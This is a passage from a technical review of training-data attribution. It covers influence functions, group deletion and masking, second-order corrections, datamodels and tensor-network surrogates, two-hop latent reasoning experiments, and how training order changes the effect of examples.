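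Suppose an analyst wants to find the two examples whose joint deletion changes a prediction most. The data contain the two copies with leverage 0.4 and two examples C and D, each with a single-deletion effect of 2, that do not interact with each other or with the copies. Ranking by single deletions selects C and D, whose joint effect is 4. It misses the copies, which have an effect of 1.67 each when deleted alone but 10 when deleted together.

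An alternative is to delete the most influential example, refit the model, recompute all the scores and repeat. Hu and colleagues prove that this adaptive method finds the best pair in cases of cancellation, provided the single most influential example belongs to that pair. The method doesn't solve the problem of amplification. In the example above, it would choose C and then D, because the copies mask each other until one of them is deleted. With a budget of four deletions, it would find the copies too.

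In their experiments, the adaptive method found groups with more influence than those found by one-pass ranking at every group size tested. This held for linear regression on concrete strength, logistic regression on waveforms and a small neural network on handwritten digits. The adaptive method requires repeated retraining, which was practical for the network only with further approximations.

Huang and colleagues judged the same adaptive method more favourably. They asked whether dropping less than 1% of the data could reverse the sign of a regression coefficient. On synthetic and real data, only the adaptive method passed all their tests. Methods that add up the effects of single examples failed some, even in regressions with one feature and an intercept. One cause of failure was masking by a small clump of points far from the rest.

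These results are compatible because the two teams set different goals. Hu and colleagues require exactly the most influential group of a given size, whereas Huang and colleagues need any small group that reverses the conclusion. The second-best group is often enough for that, and deleting a few extra examples can undo the masking. But passing a finite set of tests doesn't rule out failures on other data.

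### How large the errors are for ordinary groups

A group chosen for other reasons is not necessarily a worst case. Koh and colleagues tested this for logistic regression in 2019, using five datasets of hospital records, emails, images and biomedical text. For each dataset, they formed 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the training examples. They tried to make the approximation fail by grouping examples that shared features, belonged to the same cluster or all had a large influence in the same direction.

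The predicted and actual effects nevertheless had rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. The predictions were usually too small, often by a lot, but when removing a group lowered the test loss, the predicted drop was not reliably too small. This is probably because two errors work in opposite directions. The loss curves upwards, so a straight-line extrapolation overstates the drop, while underestimating the change in the parameters understates it.

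Rank correlation can be high even when the errors are large, if they are roughly proportional to the effects. For copies of a single example, Koh and colleagues derived almost the same factor as in linear regression, 1/(1 − ch), with h replaced by a leverage suited to the loss. Ranking groups by summed scores works if this factor is similar for all of them but can fail if it varies, as it did on synthetic data they constructed.

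The wide range of group sizes may also have raised the correlations. Removing a quarter of the data usually has a larger effect than removing a four-hundredth, and the sum of scores tends to grow with group size too. Koh and colleagues also studied the contributions of individual crowdworkers to a dataset of sentence pairs, where the number of examples a worker contributed did not predict their influence. The rank correlations were lower there, at 0.77 to 0.86, but still substantial.

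Correcting each score for leverage removes much of the underestimate. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) divides each example's influence by 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage, and adds up the results. In linear regression, this gives the sum of the exact effects of deleting each example on its own, which is 3.33 instead of 2 in the example with two copies. For logistic regression, the leverage includes a factor of p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability, so an example that the model predicts confidently has little leverage.

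They tested the method on logistic regression with five datasets of images, emails and sounds, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples at a time. Ordinary influence functions typically underestimated the effects of removing them, while the rescaled scores stayed close to the results of retraining. Rescaling helped most when the model had many features relative to the number of examples, and it gave no advantage under strong regularisation.

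The rescaled scores are still added together, so they cannot represent interactions. Rubinstein and Hopkins bound the resulting error, assuming that any two examples overlap little, as expected of distinct examples in a high-dimensional space. Duplicates violate this assumption, so the theorem does not cover removing both of the copies with leverage 0.4.

Their tests included groups of similar examples, chosen by a shared feature or by distance, and the rescaled sum remained accurate. In those datasets, an example's own leverage evidently mattered more than its overlap with others. This is consistent with the failures found by Hu and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues, because a search for the most influential group tends to select the rare clusters for which the sum is least accurate.

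Rubinstein and Hopkins also added a mislabelled copy of a test image to the training data and estimated the effect of removing it. Rescaling greatly improved the estimate. Because only one example was removed, the experiment tests individual scores rather than their sum. If an attacker inserted the image twice, each copy could mask the effect of removing the other.

### Two places to add a second-order term

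Influence functions use two linear approximations, one for the parameters and one for the test loss. Each can have a second-order correction, and the two corrections fix different errors.

Basu and colleagues correct the estimate of how the parameters respond to removing a group. They sum over the members of the group and add a term for every pair. Each pair term combines the gradient of one example with the curvature of the loss on the other, because removing the second example lets the parameters move more easily in the directions it had constrained.

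Hu and colleagues explain the correction through the series

(I − H_SS)⁻¹ = I + H_SS + H_SS² + …

First-order influence keeps only the first term of the series, and the second-order estimate keeps the first two. For two copies with leverage 0.1 each, the second-order estimate is 2.40, close to the exact 2.50. With leverage 0.4 each, the estimate is 3.60 but the exact answer is 10, because each term in the series is 80% as large as the one before. The correction therefore works best when the error is moderate.

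Basu and colleagues tested their correction on logistic regression for handwritten digits. With half the training data removed, it improved the correlation with retraining by over 55%. It made little difference for small random groups, but for groups from a single class it improved the correlation by at least 15% at every size. For a neural network with two hidden layers, both the first-order and second-order estimates were too small, and neither correlated significantly with the actual effects.

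Heo and colleagues instead correct how the test loss responds to a change in the parameters, and keep the first-order estimate of the change itself. Let N be the number of training examples, H the Hessian of the training loss, and uᵢ the inverse of H times the gradient on example i. Removing example i shifts the parameters by approximately uᵢ/N. The estimated shift for a group S is u_S/N, where u_S is the sum of its members' uᵢ, so the method still treats the shifts as additive.

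The next step is to expand the test loss f to second order around the trained parameters. If H_f is the matrix of second derivatives of f, the estimated change in test loss is

(1/N) ∇f · u_S + (1/(2N²)) u_Sᵀ H_f u_S.

The first term is the usual sum of influence scores. The second splits into one term for every pair of examples in the group, including each example paired with itself:

κ(a, b) = u_aᵀ H_f u_b.

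For two different examples a and b, κ(a, b)/N² estimates the additive contrast. A positive value means redundancy and a negative value means complementarity. Only the first term changes sign when examples are added instead of removed.

In the earlier case of 100 numbers with mean 0, removing two numbers equal to 10 raises the loss on a test value of 1 by 0.225. The first-order sum is 0.200, and the second-order term adds 0.020, leaving an error of 0.005. That error comes from the estimated parameter shift, which the method doesn't correct. This was the only source of error for the two copies with leverage 0.4. The method would again estimate their effect as 2 instead of 10, because a linear model's prediction has no curvature and H_f is therefore zero.

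### When similar examples are redundant and when they are complementary

For logistic regression with two classes, the pair term has a simple form:

κ(a, b) = (p_a − y_a)(p_b − y_b) · s(a, b).

Here y is the label (0 or 1), p is the predicted probability of a 1, and s measures how similar the two inputs are in the directions that matter for the test loss. Each bracket is negative if its example belongs to class 1 and positive if it belongs to class 0, so the product of the two brackets is positive when the labels match and negative when they differ.

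Suppose the model predicts p = 0.8 for two similar inputs. If both have the label 1, the product of their errors (p minus the label) is 0.04. The examples push the model in the same direction, so the second adds less once the first is there. If one has the label 0, the product is −0.16, and the examples push the model in opposite directions. Adding just one would move the boundary between the classes too far, while having both helps to place it correctly. Butler and colleagues likewise found redundancy between very similar images in CIFAR-10 and synergy between images of different classes.

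The sign reverses when s is negative, and two examples of the same class can then be complementary. Heo and colleagues derive a similar formula for neural networks with many classes, where the vectors of prediction errors replace the two brackets and the gradients of the outputs replace the inputs. In that formula, the sign follows the same rule only under further conditions, such as the two inputs having similar gradients.

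The measured averages fit the theory. In three image classifiers, average κ was lowest between different classes whose images look similar and highest between images of the same class.

### How well the correction predicts retraining

Heo and colleagues compared the estimates with retraining for six combinations of dataset and model. These were logistic regression and a small network on MNIST (handwritten digits), a small network on FashionMNIST (images of clothing), a larger one on CIFAR-10, and small networks on two regression datasets. For each combination, they formed 50 groups by choosing a random training example and adding the examples on which the model's outputs were most similar to its output on that example. Each group had 400 examples, except on one small dataset, where each had 100. They retrained the model without each group and measured the average change in test loss.

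The correction gave the highest rank correlation in all six cases, improving on first-order influence by up to 0.67. The first-order correlations ranged from strong on MNIST to near zero in the harder cases. TRAK and TracIn, which also add up individual scores, did about as well as first-order influence.

Adding Basu and colleagues' correction to first-order influence gave unstable results, and adding it to the new term either barely changed the results or made them substantially worse. Heo and colleagues attribute this to neural network training, in which the parameters need not respond smoothly to changes in the examples' weights, even though the test loss is a smooth function of the parameters. So the correction works less well for neural networks, although it comes closer to the joint effect of two copies on a linear model's prediction.

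Each group in this experiment was deliberately made up of similar examples, so the near-zero correlations do not show that sums fail for random groups. For random 1% subsets of CIFAR-10, the additive method MAGIC had a rank correlation of 0.96. The results suggest that the high correlations found in 2019 do not extend to every setting. In this experiment, the groups within each case were the same size, so size could not help with the ranking, and most of the models were neural networks.

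### Choosing training data without choosing the same thing twice

The correction can also help developers select training data. The usual method picks the examples with the highest individual scores, which tend to resemble one another. Heo and colleagues instead add one example at a time and choose the one that minimises

−(1/N) ∇f · uᵢ + (1/N²) u_Sᵀ H_f uᵢ + (1/(2N²)) uᵢᵀ H_f uᵢ,

where S is now the set of examples chosen so far. The first term favours an example that lowers the test loss by itself. The second penalises overlap with the examples already in S, and the third penalises an example that would move the parameters too far on its own.

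On MNIST and FashionMNIST, training on the examples with the highest first-order scores gave worse results than training on a random selection. When the selection was small, those examples came from only a few classes. The new rule balanced the classes about as evenly as random selection did and achieved a lower test loss than the other methods.

They then used the rule to choose data for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. For each of seven tasks, they selected 13,534 examples from about 270,000 instructions with responses. They compared the rule with methods including LESS, which scores examples by how similar their gradients are to those of the target task, and RDS+ and NV-Embed, which compare representations of the texts. The table shows average scores over five random seeds.

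| Task | Random | Additive influence | LESS | RDS+ | NV-Embed | Heo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.75 | 19.35 | 41.83 | 58.44 | 57.97 | 52.69 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 24.65 | 20.63 | 8.82 | 24.65 | 8.43 | 30.94 |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 90.03 | 88.72 | 90.11 | 88.70 | 89.01 | 90.44 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 56.46 | 48.66 | 62.11 | 52.19 | 53.94 | 63.43 |
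| PIQA (physical common sense) | 77.50 | 77.38 | 77.40 | 75.14 | 75.13 | 79.39 |
| ECQA (common sense) | 69.85 | 69.52 | 71.19 | 70.88 | 71.75 | 71.17 |
| SQuAD (reading) | 75.76 | 76.92 | 76.73 | 57.60 | 76.52 | 79.87 |
| Average | 63.00 | 57.31 | 61.17 | 61.09 | 61.82 | 66.85 |

The new rule did best on five of the seven tasks and was the only method to beat random selection on all of them. Its average was 66.85, against 63.00 for random selection and 57.31 for additive influence. About half of its average advantage over additive influence comes from GSM8K, where additive influence did particularly badly. The extra computation was small, about 0.07 GPU-hours per task after 31 GPU-hours of shared computation.

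The additive method used the same model and gradients, so the gap between the two methods is good evidence that the second-order terms help. But only one of the two terms missing from the additive method concerns interactions between examples. The other would penalise an example with an unusually large effect on the parameters even if no other example resembled it. Testing a version with only that penalty would show how much of the gain comes from avoiding redundancy.

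The experiment also provides little evidence of how accurately the formula estimates interactions in a large language model. The formula describes the effect of adding examples to an existing training set, but Heo and colleagues computed it for a model fine-tuned on a random sample, then started again from the original model and trained only on the selected examples.

On GSM8K, both methods based on text representations did better than the new rule, although they choose the texts most similar to the target task and have no penalty for choosing texts that are similar to each other. Heo and colleagues suggest this is because GSM8K has a narrow format, with short elementary arithmetic problems and single integer answers. If so, a model may benefit from many problems of the same kind, and a penalty on overlap can exclude useful examples.

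*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* also penalises overlap, but measures uncertainty instead of loss. It approximates the network with a statistical model that gives each prediction a variance, and scores a group by how much removing it would increase uncertainty about a test prediction. If two identical training examples match the test input, and the prior and noise variances are both 1, adding the first example provides 0.35 nats of information (a nat is a unit like the bit) and adding the second provides only 0.20. Removing them one after the other loses 0.20 and then 0.35, so redundancy again makes later additions matter less and later removals matter more.

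The variance in that model depends on the inputs but not on the labels. Two similar examples therefore count as equally redundant whether or not their labels match, so the score cannot represent the complementarity that Heo and colleagues derive for similar examples from different classes.

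## Examples that help only in combination, and models of whole subsets

Suppose a language model learns from one document that Paris is in France and from another that France is in Europe. A test question then asks which continent Paris is in. If the model needs both facts to answer, the documents are complementary, and the losses might be the ones in the earlier table: 8 with neither document, 8 with either one and 1 with both. A datamodel needs only one product term to describe them:

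loss = 8 − 7 · zP · zF.

As before, each z is 1 if its document (P for Paris, F for France) is in the training set and 0 if it isn't.

### Every result is a sum of product terms

This works for any number of training groups, where a group can be one example, one document or a whole dataset. Let v be the test loss or any other result of training. Then

v = c₀ + Σ cᵢzᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ + Σ cᵢⱼₖzᵢzⱼzₖ + …

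Heidari and colleagues prove that every function of which groups are in the training set has exactly one expansion of this kind. One can find the coefficients by starting with the smallest sets. The constant c₀ is the loss without any of the groups, cᵢ is the change from adding group i alone, and cᵢⱼ is the additive contrast of i and j. The coefficient for three groups is whatever the smaller terms leave unexplained when all three are present. For a set A of any size, it is

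c_A = Σ (−1)^(|A| − |B|) v(B), summed over all subsets B of A,

where |A| is the number of groups in A.

The full expansion has one coefficient for every subset, so it fits any results perfectly and requires no assumptions about how models learn. Leaving out terms introduces assumptions. The interaction degree of a datamodel is the largest number of groups in any of its product terms, and a linear datamodel has degree one. With 24 groups, a linear datamodel has 25 coefficients. Adding all pairs brings the total to 301, adding all triples brings it to 2,325, and the full expansion has 16,777,216.

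A linear datamodel can fit well even when each fact is useless on its own. Suppose the loss is 1 when the training set includes both of two documents and 8 otherwise. If training sets include each document independently half of the time, the best linear fit predicts a loss of 9.75 with neither document, 6.25 with one and 2.75 with both. Every prediction is off by 1.75, yet the fit accounts for two thirds of the variance in the losses. If training sets include each document 90% of the time, it accounts for 95%. A high correlation is therefore weak evidence that two groups of examples don't interact. The fit gets worse as a question requires more facts. For a question that needs k facts, each present half of the time, the linear fit accounts for k/(2^k − 1) of the variance, which is 43% for three facts and 1% for ten.

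### A single product can contain every interaction

If influence is purely multiplicative and group j multiplies the loss by aⱼ, the loss is

L₀ × (1 − (1 − a₁)z₁) × (1 − (1 − a₂)z₂) × …

Each bracket equals aⱼ if group j is present and 1 if it is absent. With three groups that each halve a loss of 8, multiplying out the brackets gives

8 − 4(z₁ + z₂ + z₃) + 2(z₁z₂ + z₁z₃ + z₂z₃) − z₁z₂z₃.

Multiplicative influence, the simplest alternative to additive influence, contains interactions of every possible degree. If each of 24 groups multiplies the loss by its own factor other than 1, all 16.8 million coefficients are non-zero, although just 25 numbers (the initial loss and the 24 factors) determine them. A high interaction degree therefore doesn't have to mean that the data has complicated effects.

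Tensor rank is a measure of complexity that takes this into account. One can arrange the losses for all subsets in a table, or tensor, with one dimension per group and two positions along each dimension, for absent and present. The rank is the smallest number R of products that add up to the table:

v = Σᵣ Πⱼ (αᵣⱼ + βᵣⱼzⱼ), with r running from 1 to R.

Multiplicative influence has rank one, or rank two if the loss has a floor above zero. The loss in the Paris example also has rank two, and would still have rank two if the question required twenty facts. Additive influence is more complex by this measure. A theorem by Heidari and colleagues implies that the sum of 24 separate effects has rank 24, although a sum of two products can approximate it arbitrarily closely.

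The theorem concerns an evaluation with m questions, where the model answers a question correctly if and only if its training data include every group that question needs. The degree of the average accuracy is then the largest number of groups that any question needs, and its rank is at most m. Longer chains of reasoning raise the degree but not this limit on the rank.

Redundant sources make the expansion longer. Suppose documents 1 and 2 both say that Paris is in France, and documents 3 and 4 both say that France is in Europe. The model answers correctly if it has at least one document of each kind, so its accuracy is

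(z₁ + z₂ − z₁z₂)(z₃ + z₄ − z₃z₄).

This has nine product terms when multiplied out. Documents 1 and 3 are complementary, and their term z₁z₃ has a positive coefficient. Documents 1 and 2 are redundant, but there is no z₁z₂ term, because neither is any use without document 3 or 4. Their redundancy first appears in terms with three documents, such as −z₁z₂z₃. Someone who looked only at pairs, with no other documents in the training set, would miss the redundancy.

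Heidari and colleagues use the same function to show what information individual scores leave out. By symmetry, each document has a Shapley value of 1/4, so the scores of any two documents add up to 1/2. But only four of the six possible pairs give a correct answer, so even exact Shapley values don't distinguish those pairs from the other two.

### How much a linear datamodel misses

Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, worked out how well the best linear datamodel can do. The first step is to replace the values 0 and 1 with −1 and +1. With x in place of z, the loss in the Paris example becomes

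6.25 − 1.75xP − 1.75xF − 1.75xPxF.

If the training sets include each example independently half of the time, the terms of such an expansion are uncorrelated, and the variance of the loss is the sum of the squared coefficients. The best linear datamodel keeps only the terms with one variable. In this case it keeps two of the three equal coefficients, which is why it accounts for two thirds of the variance.

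It is possible to estimate the misfit without fitting a datamodel. One trains models on pairs of related subsets. To make the second subset, one goes through the first and, with probability 1 − ρ for each example, decides again at random whether to include it. The covariance between the losses of the two models is then

ρW₁ + ρ²W₂ + ρ³W₃ + …,

where W_k is the sum of the squared coefficients of the terms with k examples. At ρ = 1/2, the additive part of the variance shrinks to a half and the part from pairs shrinks to a quarter. The losses in the Paris example have a variance of 9.19, so the covariance would be 4.59 if the effects added, but it is actually 3.83. Repeating the measurement for several values of ρ separates the degrees. This reveals how much interaction there is, but not which examples are responsible.

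### Searching for the examples that interact

CIFAR-10 has too many pairs of training images to fit every interaction. Butler and colleagues instead fit boosted decision trees, which are small trees fitted in sequence, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. A path through a tree checks whether a few particular images are in the training set, so it corresponds to a product of those images' variables. An existing algorithm converts the fitted trees exactly into an expansion in variables that equal −1 or +1, and the method keeps only the largest coefficients.

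Trees find an interaction most easily if its parts also have some effect of their own. Complementary pairs meet this condition. Each of the two documents about Paris and France lowers the loss by 3.5 on average, because half of the training sets include the other one. But with a chain of ten facts, the average effect of one fact is only 1/512 of the total drop, and a search that builds up from single effects will probably miss the interaction. When Butler and colleagues simulated strong interactions whose parts had no effects of their own, boosted trees did poorly.

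The case study reused the 300,000 CIFAR-10 classifiers from the original work on linear datamodels to look for interactions that affected 60 test images, six from each class. The redundant and synergistic images described earlier come from this search.

The case study is more useful as an illustration than as a measurement. For each test image, the selection rule picks the pairs with the most extreme coefficients in each direction, so it always returns one redundant pair and one synergistic pair, even if both interactions are weak. Butler and colleagues call the rule a heuristic and mention a test image of a frog for which the "synergistic" pair consisted of redundant bird images. They attribute this to strong higher-order interactions. Such errors can occur partly because the rule uses coefficients from a 0/1 coding, which describe the effect of a pair when the training set contains no other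 images. Each of the 300,000 models was trained on about 25,000 images, so these coefficients extrapolate far beyond the data. The case study doesn't report how much the interactions improve predictions for new subsets.

### Predicting from similar training sets

Zhang and colleagues do not list interactions at all. Their kernel surrogate predicts the result for a new training set from the results for similar ones:

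g(s) = Σᵢ θᵢ exp(−γdᵢ).

The sum runs over the training sets with known results. The distance dᵢ is the number of groups that are in exactly one of set i and s. Penalized regression determines the weights θᵢ, and held-out results determine γ, which controls how quickly the influence of one set on another fades with distance. Each exponential is a product with a factor of e^(−γ) for every group on which the two sets differ, so it has tensor rank one and contains interactions of every degree, as multiplicative influence does.

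With enough terms, a kernel surrogate can match any function of the subsets. When only a few results are available, it relies on the assumption that similar training sets give similar results. The table compares the residual errors of linear and kernel surrogates in four settings. The numbers are comparable only within a row, since the settings measure different things.

| Setting | Linear | Kernel |
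|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.4 ± 0.9 | 1.0 ± 0.0 |
| Modular arithmetic | 4.6 ± 1.3 | 1.5 ± 0.4 |
| Examples in a prompt | 0.8 ± 0.2 | 0.4 ± 0.1 |
| Multi-objective reinforcement learning | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 0.1 ± 0.1 |

The reductions on CIFAR-10 and modular arithmetic are large compared with the spreads, but the reduction in reinforcement learning, where a system learned ten tasks for a simulated robot arm, is not. The third row covers examples that an already trained model reads in its prompt, so it provides little evidence about training.

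The kernel surrogate ranked subsets only slightly better than the linear one in some settings. For the robot tasks, the rank correlation with actual results rose from 0.76 to 0.80. For sums modulo 97, it rose from 0.18 to 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.12 for the kernel surrogate. In the arithmetic experiments, Zhang and colleagues divided the problems into 25 groups by the size of the two numbers. They sampled 50 subsets and used 40 to fit the surrogates, which leaves ten for testing. Ten is very few for a rank correlation, and 40 results are not many for fitting even the 26 coefficients of a linear surrogate.

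Interaction between training examples depends on the training method as well as the data. In one experiment, a small transformer learned to compute a² + ab + b² modulo 97. With ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the loss surface around its parameters became increasingly curved, and the rank correlation of the linear surrogate, which sums the effects of individual examples, eventually dropped to 0.01. Two training methods that favour flatter surfaces kept the correlation roughly constant. The kernel surrogate worked with all three methods.

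### A task with built-in interactions

Tensor network datamodels, which Heidari and colleagues introduced in October 2026, limit the tensor rank instead of the interaction degree. One version is the sum of R products given above, which needs 2R numbers per group. Another, the tensor train, multiplies a chain of small matrices, one per group, and each group's matrix depends on whether the group is present. A few numbers carried along the chain summarise the groups so far. In the example with four documents, two numbers are enough if documents that state the same fact are next to each other.

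In the main test, a transformer has to apply three shifts in a row to a number between 0 and 30, starting again from 0 after 30. For example, shifts of 4, 7 and 3 take 2 to 6, then 13, then 16. Each shift is written as a symbol whose meaning the model has to learn. There are 24 optional training groups, with three interchangeable groups teaching each shift. Each question needs two of these shifts and a third that is always in the training data. If the training data includes none of the groups that teach a needed shift, the training procedure makes its symbol mean a shift of zero, which leads to a wrong answer. The task therefore has interactions built in, because groups that teach the same shift are redundant and groups that teach different shifts are complementary.

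Heidari and colleagues trained a separate transformer from scratch on each of up to 1,024 subsets (0.006% of all possible subsets) and recorded the log probability of the correct final answer. In the second and third columns of the table, always predicting the average result would give an error of 1. The last column shows the error, in natural-log units, in predicting the result of removing all three groups that teach one shift from the full training set.

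| Datamodel | Error, 512 subsets | Error, 1,024 subsets | Error for joint removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.687 | 0.669 | 2.74 |
| Pairwise | 0.467 | 0.348 | 2.13 |
| Up to triples | 0.510 | 0.342 | 3.87 |
| Kernel | 0.386 | 0.257 | 2.10 |
| Sum of products | 0.148 | 0.087 | 1.94 |
| Tensor train | 0.188 | 0.071 | 1.40 |

Both tensor models did better with 512 subsets than any other model in the table did with 1,024. Doubling the number of subsets barely helped the linear model, because its main problem is the missing interaction terms. If the result depended only on whether the training data covered both shifts, a linear model would have an error of 0.60 even with unlimited data. This limit is about 0.19 for the pairwise model and 0.03 for the model with triples. The actual errors of these two models are much higher, so most of the difficulty for the model with triples is probably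 in estimating more than 2,000 coefficients from about 1,000 results, which low rank makes easier by tying the coefficients together.

Removing a single group should change little in this task, since two others teach the same shift. But the linear model's predictions for single removals had an error of 1.18, about twice the 0.56 of a rule based only on the number of groups left. The linear model had divided the value of each shift among the three groups that teach it, so it predicted that removing any one of them would matter.

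The tensor train could use either a random order of the groups or one that reflected which groups teach which shift, and with real data nobody would know the second order in advance. The sum of products doesn't depend on the order and did almost as well, so the choice of order can't explain most of the tensor train's advantage. A third type of tensor network, which arranges the groups in a tree, had an error of 0.766, worse than the linear model's. Low rank is evidently not enough if the model has the wrong structure or is hard to fit.

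Better predictions also did not reliably lead to better choices of training data, because a datamodel only has to get the top of the ranking right to choose a good set. In a similar task with 12 groups, questions needed three shifts, and Heidari and colleagues used the datamodels to find triples of groups that together teach all three. Only 8 of the 220 possible triples do. With 160 new training runs, the tensor train had an average precision of 0.76 and the datamodel with triples had 0.32. When choosing the best set of four groups, however, these two and the kernel model all made a correct first choice every time. In the 24-group task with 1,024 subsets, the tensor train's first choice covered the needed shifts in 8 of 10 cases, while the first choices of the kernel model and the datamodel with triples covered them in all 10.

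### Fine-tuning on less artificial data

Heidari and colleagues also fine-tuned the language model Qwen2-7B on facts that link sports to kinds of music. Each of the five links had one group of documents about the sport and another about the music, and either group could be included or left out. Linear datamodels explained 58% of the variance in results for new subsets, pairwise datamodels 57% and a single tensor model 67%. Averaging several tensor models increased this to 73%.

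The comparison uses only 88 different subsets, split in 15 different ways into fitting and test sets. The standard deviations across splits were 0.05 for the linear model, 0.11 for the pairwise model and 0.08 for the single tensor model. Choosing the best of eight tensor fits gave an R² of only 0.616, so the advantage of a single fit is partly due to chance.

It is also unclear whether the advantage comes from the expected interactions. A datamodel with product terms for just the five matching pairs of sport and music did slightly worse than the linear one (0.556), although in a separate analysis both the pairwise and tensor models identified four of the five pairs as the strongest. The tensor model may have gained more from a general pattern that a few products can describe but five pair terms cannot, such as every group helping less when many others are present.

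A linear datamodel appeared nearly as good as a tensor one at estimating the average effects of groups of training examples from AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic. Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, on all 256 subsets of eight groups that differed in text length, duplication, wrong labels and the mix of topics. They then used datamodels to estimate each group's average effect from 128 of the results. For the Banzhaf value, which averages the effect of adding a group over all subsets of the others, the relative error was 0.170 for the linear model and 0.163 for the tensor train. For Shapley values, the errors were 0.356 and 0.329, while a method that estimates Shapley values directly had a much lower error of 0.123.

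But this test requires only averages, which a linear datamodel's coefficients estimate even when groups interact. In the Paris example, the linear fit is wrong about all four losses, but its coefficient of −3.5 for each document is exactly the Banzhaf value. Another experiment on AG News used naive Bayes, a simple classifier based on word counts, and tested predictions for individual subsets of ten groups. With known results for 128 subsets, the linear datamodel had an error of 0.522 and the tensor train 0.041. With 512, half of all subsets, the linear error was still 0.479.

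A linear datamodel may therefore be adequate for estimating what a group of examples contributes on average, even where it predicts the results of particular training sets badly. The naive Bayes result also shows that large interactions don't require chains of reasoning or even gradient descent. In a classifier that counts words, the interactions more likely come from diminishing returns and from how a group's usefulness depends on the mix of topics and labels in the other groups.

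### Do language models combine facts they learned separately?

None of these experiments tests whether a language model would answer the question about Paris after training on the two documents. In the task with shifts, the transformer wrote out each intermediate number, so it never had to combine two shifts in one step. Answering the question about Paris directly is harder because the model has to recall that Paris is in France and use this to recall the continent, without writing out the intermediate step.

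Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2025) tested whether language models can combine two facts to answer a question in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. They fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, such as the name of a person's spouse and the city where that spouse was born, and then asked where the person's spouse was born. The models could answer if they wrote out the intermediate step. If they had to answer immediately and had learned the two facts from separate documents, they did no better than chance, and the test loss showed no sign that they had combined the facts. They could combine facts without writing out the intermediate step when both were in the same document, or when one was invented and they already knew the other from their original training.

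The same two documents can have an additive contrast of zero when the model must answer immediately and a strongly negative one when it can write down the intermediate step first. Whether training examples are complementary therefore depends on how the model is tested as well as on their content.

The failure might also be specific to fine-tuning on a small set of invented facts, as Balesni and colleagues warn. Pretraining usually presents a fact in many contexts. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning on natural facts*, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) tested models on unusual combinations of real facts, for example by asking for the chemical element whose atomic number is the age at which someone died. Without any written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro answered more than half of the two-step questions correctly, while GPT-4 answered about one in ten. No model did much better than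 chance on four-step questions. The training texts probably didn't contain the answers to such odd questions, but nobody retrained the models without one of the facts, so the results are only indirect evidence of an interaction between training examples.

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers from scratch on single facts and on examples that combined two of them. The models learned to form new combinations only when training continued long after they had fitted the training data. Even then, they failed on facts that had never appeared in a combined example. If large models learn in a similar way, two documents may be complementary only when the rest of the training data has taught the model to combine such facts. This would be an interaction between many more than two examples.

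Models can also combine facts that don't belong together. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) examined five language models. After fine-tuning on people who shared two attributes, the models inferred the second attribute for new people from the first. They did so when the inference was reasonable, as with a person's city and language, but also when the attributes had no causal connection, as with sport and music. A document about a person's sport and others that link the sport to a kind of music can together produce a false claim about that person, which none of them would produce alone.

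## Order and timing: when the same example has a different effect

A datamodel's input records which documents a model trained on, but not when. The datamodel therefore makes the same prediction whether the document about Paris came before or after the one about France, even though the two orders usually lead to different parameters in gradient descent.

### Swapping two steps

Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of the losses on examples 1 and 2 at the current parameters θ. Let H₁ and H₂ be the matrices of second derivatives, which describe how those gradients change as the parameters move. A step on example 1 moves the parameters by −ηg₁. This changes the gradient on example 2 from g₂ to about g₂ − ηH₂g₁, so a second step, on example 2, leads to

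θ − ηg₁ − ηg₂ + η²H₂g₁.

In the other order, the last term is η²H₁g₂. The final parameters therefore differ by about

η²(H₂g₁ − H₁g₂).

This is exact for quadratic losses, and for other smooth losses the error is of order η³.

The last term in each order is the interaction between the two examples, so the order effect is the difference between two interactions. Examples can interact without any order effect. For instance, two identical examples interact strongly, but swapping them changes nothing.

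In the earlier model of drink prices, the order of the same two examples determines whether training lowers the test loss, which is measured on the price of a coffee. Training on the price of a tea and then on the total for a tea and a coffee lowers the loss from 50 to 28.125. In the reverse order, the loss stays at 50. The step on the total does nothing because the total is already right, and the step on the tea changes only the tea estimate.

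Swapping two neighbouring steps in a real training run usually has a negligible effect. A step moves the parameters by an amount proportional to the learning rate η, while swapping two steps changes the result by an amount proportional to η². If η times the curvature is 0.01, the swap changes the parameters by about 1% as much as a single step does.

Over a long run, these small differences can add up. Suppose a model's single parameter starts at 0, and the model trains on 200 examples, half labelled −1 and half labelled +1. Each step moves the parameter 1% of the way to the example's label. Swapping two neighbouring steps with different labels changes the parameter by 0.0002. But training on all the −1 labels first leaves the parameter at 0.40, and training on them last leaves it at −0.40, because reversing the blocks swaps all 10,000 pairs with different labels. In a random shuffle, most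 of the pairwise effects cancel, and the final parameter's standard deviation is about 0.03.

Halving the step size and doubling the number of examples leaves the gap between the two block orders at 0.80 but further shrinks the spread across random shuffles. Small steps therefore limit order effects when the data is shuffled, but not when developers train on one kind of data first and another kind later.

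### Why subset models and final scores miss order

If each training run shuffles its data differently, a datamodel fits the average result over many orders and treats the differences between orders as noise. If every run uses the same order, the datamodel's coefficients apply only to that order. Extending the input to cover order would take much more computation, since ten examples have 1,024 subsets but more than 3.6 million orders.

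An influence function has a different limitation, because it uses only the final model. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) points out that it gives two copies of a training example the same score even if one came at the start of training and the other at the end. This is correct if training runs to convergence on a strongly convex loss, because every order then reaches the same minimum. But large language models are often trained on each document only once and stopped well before convergence.

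### Scores that change with the order

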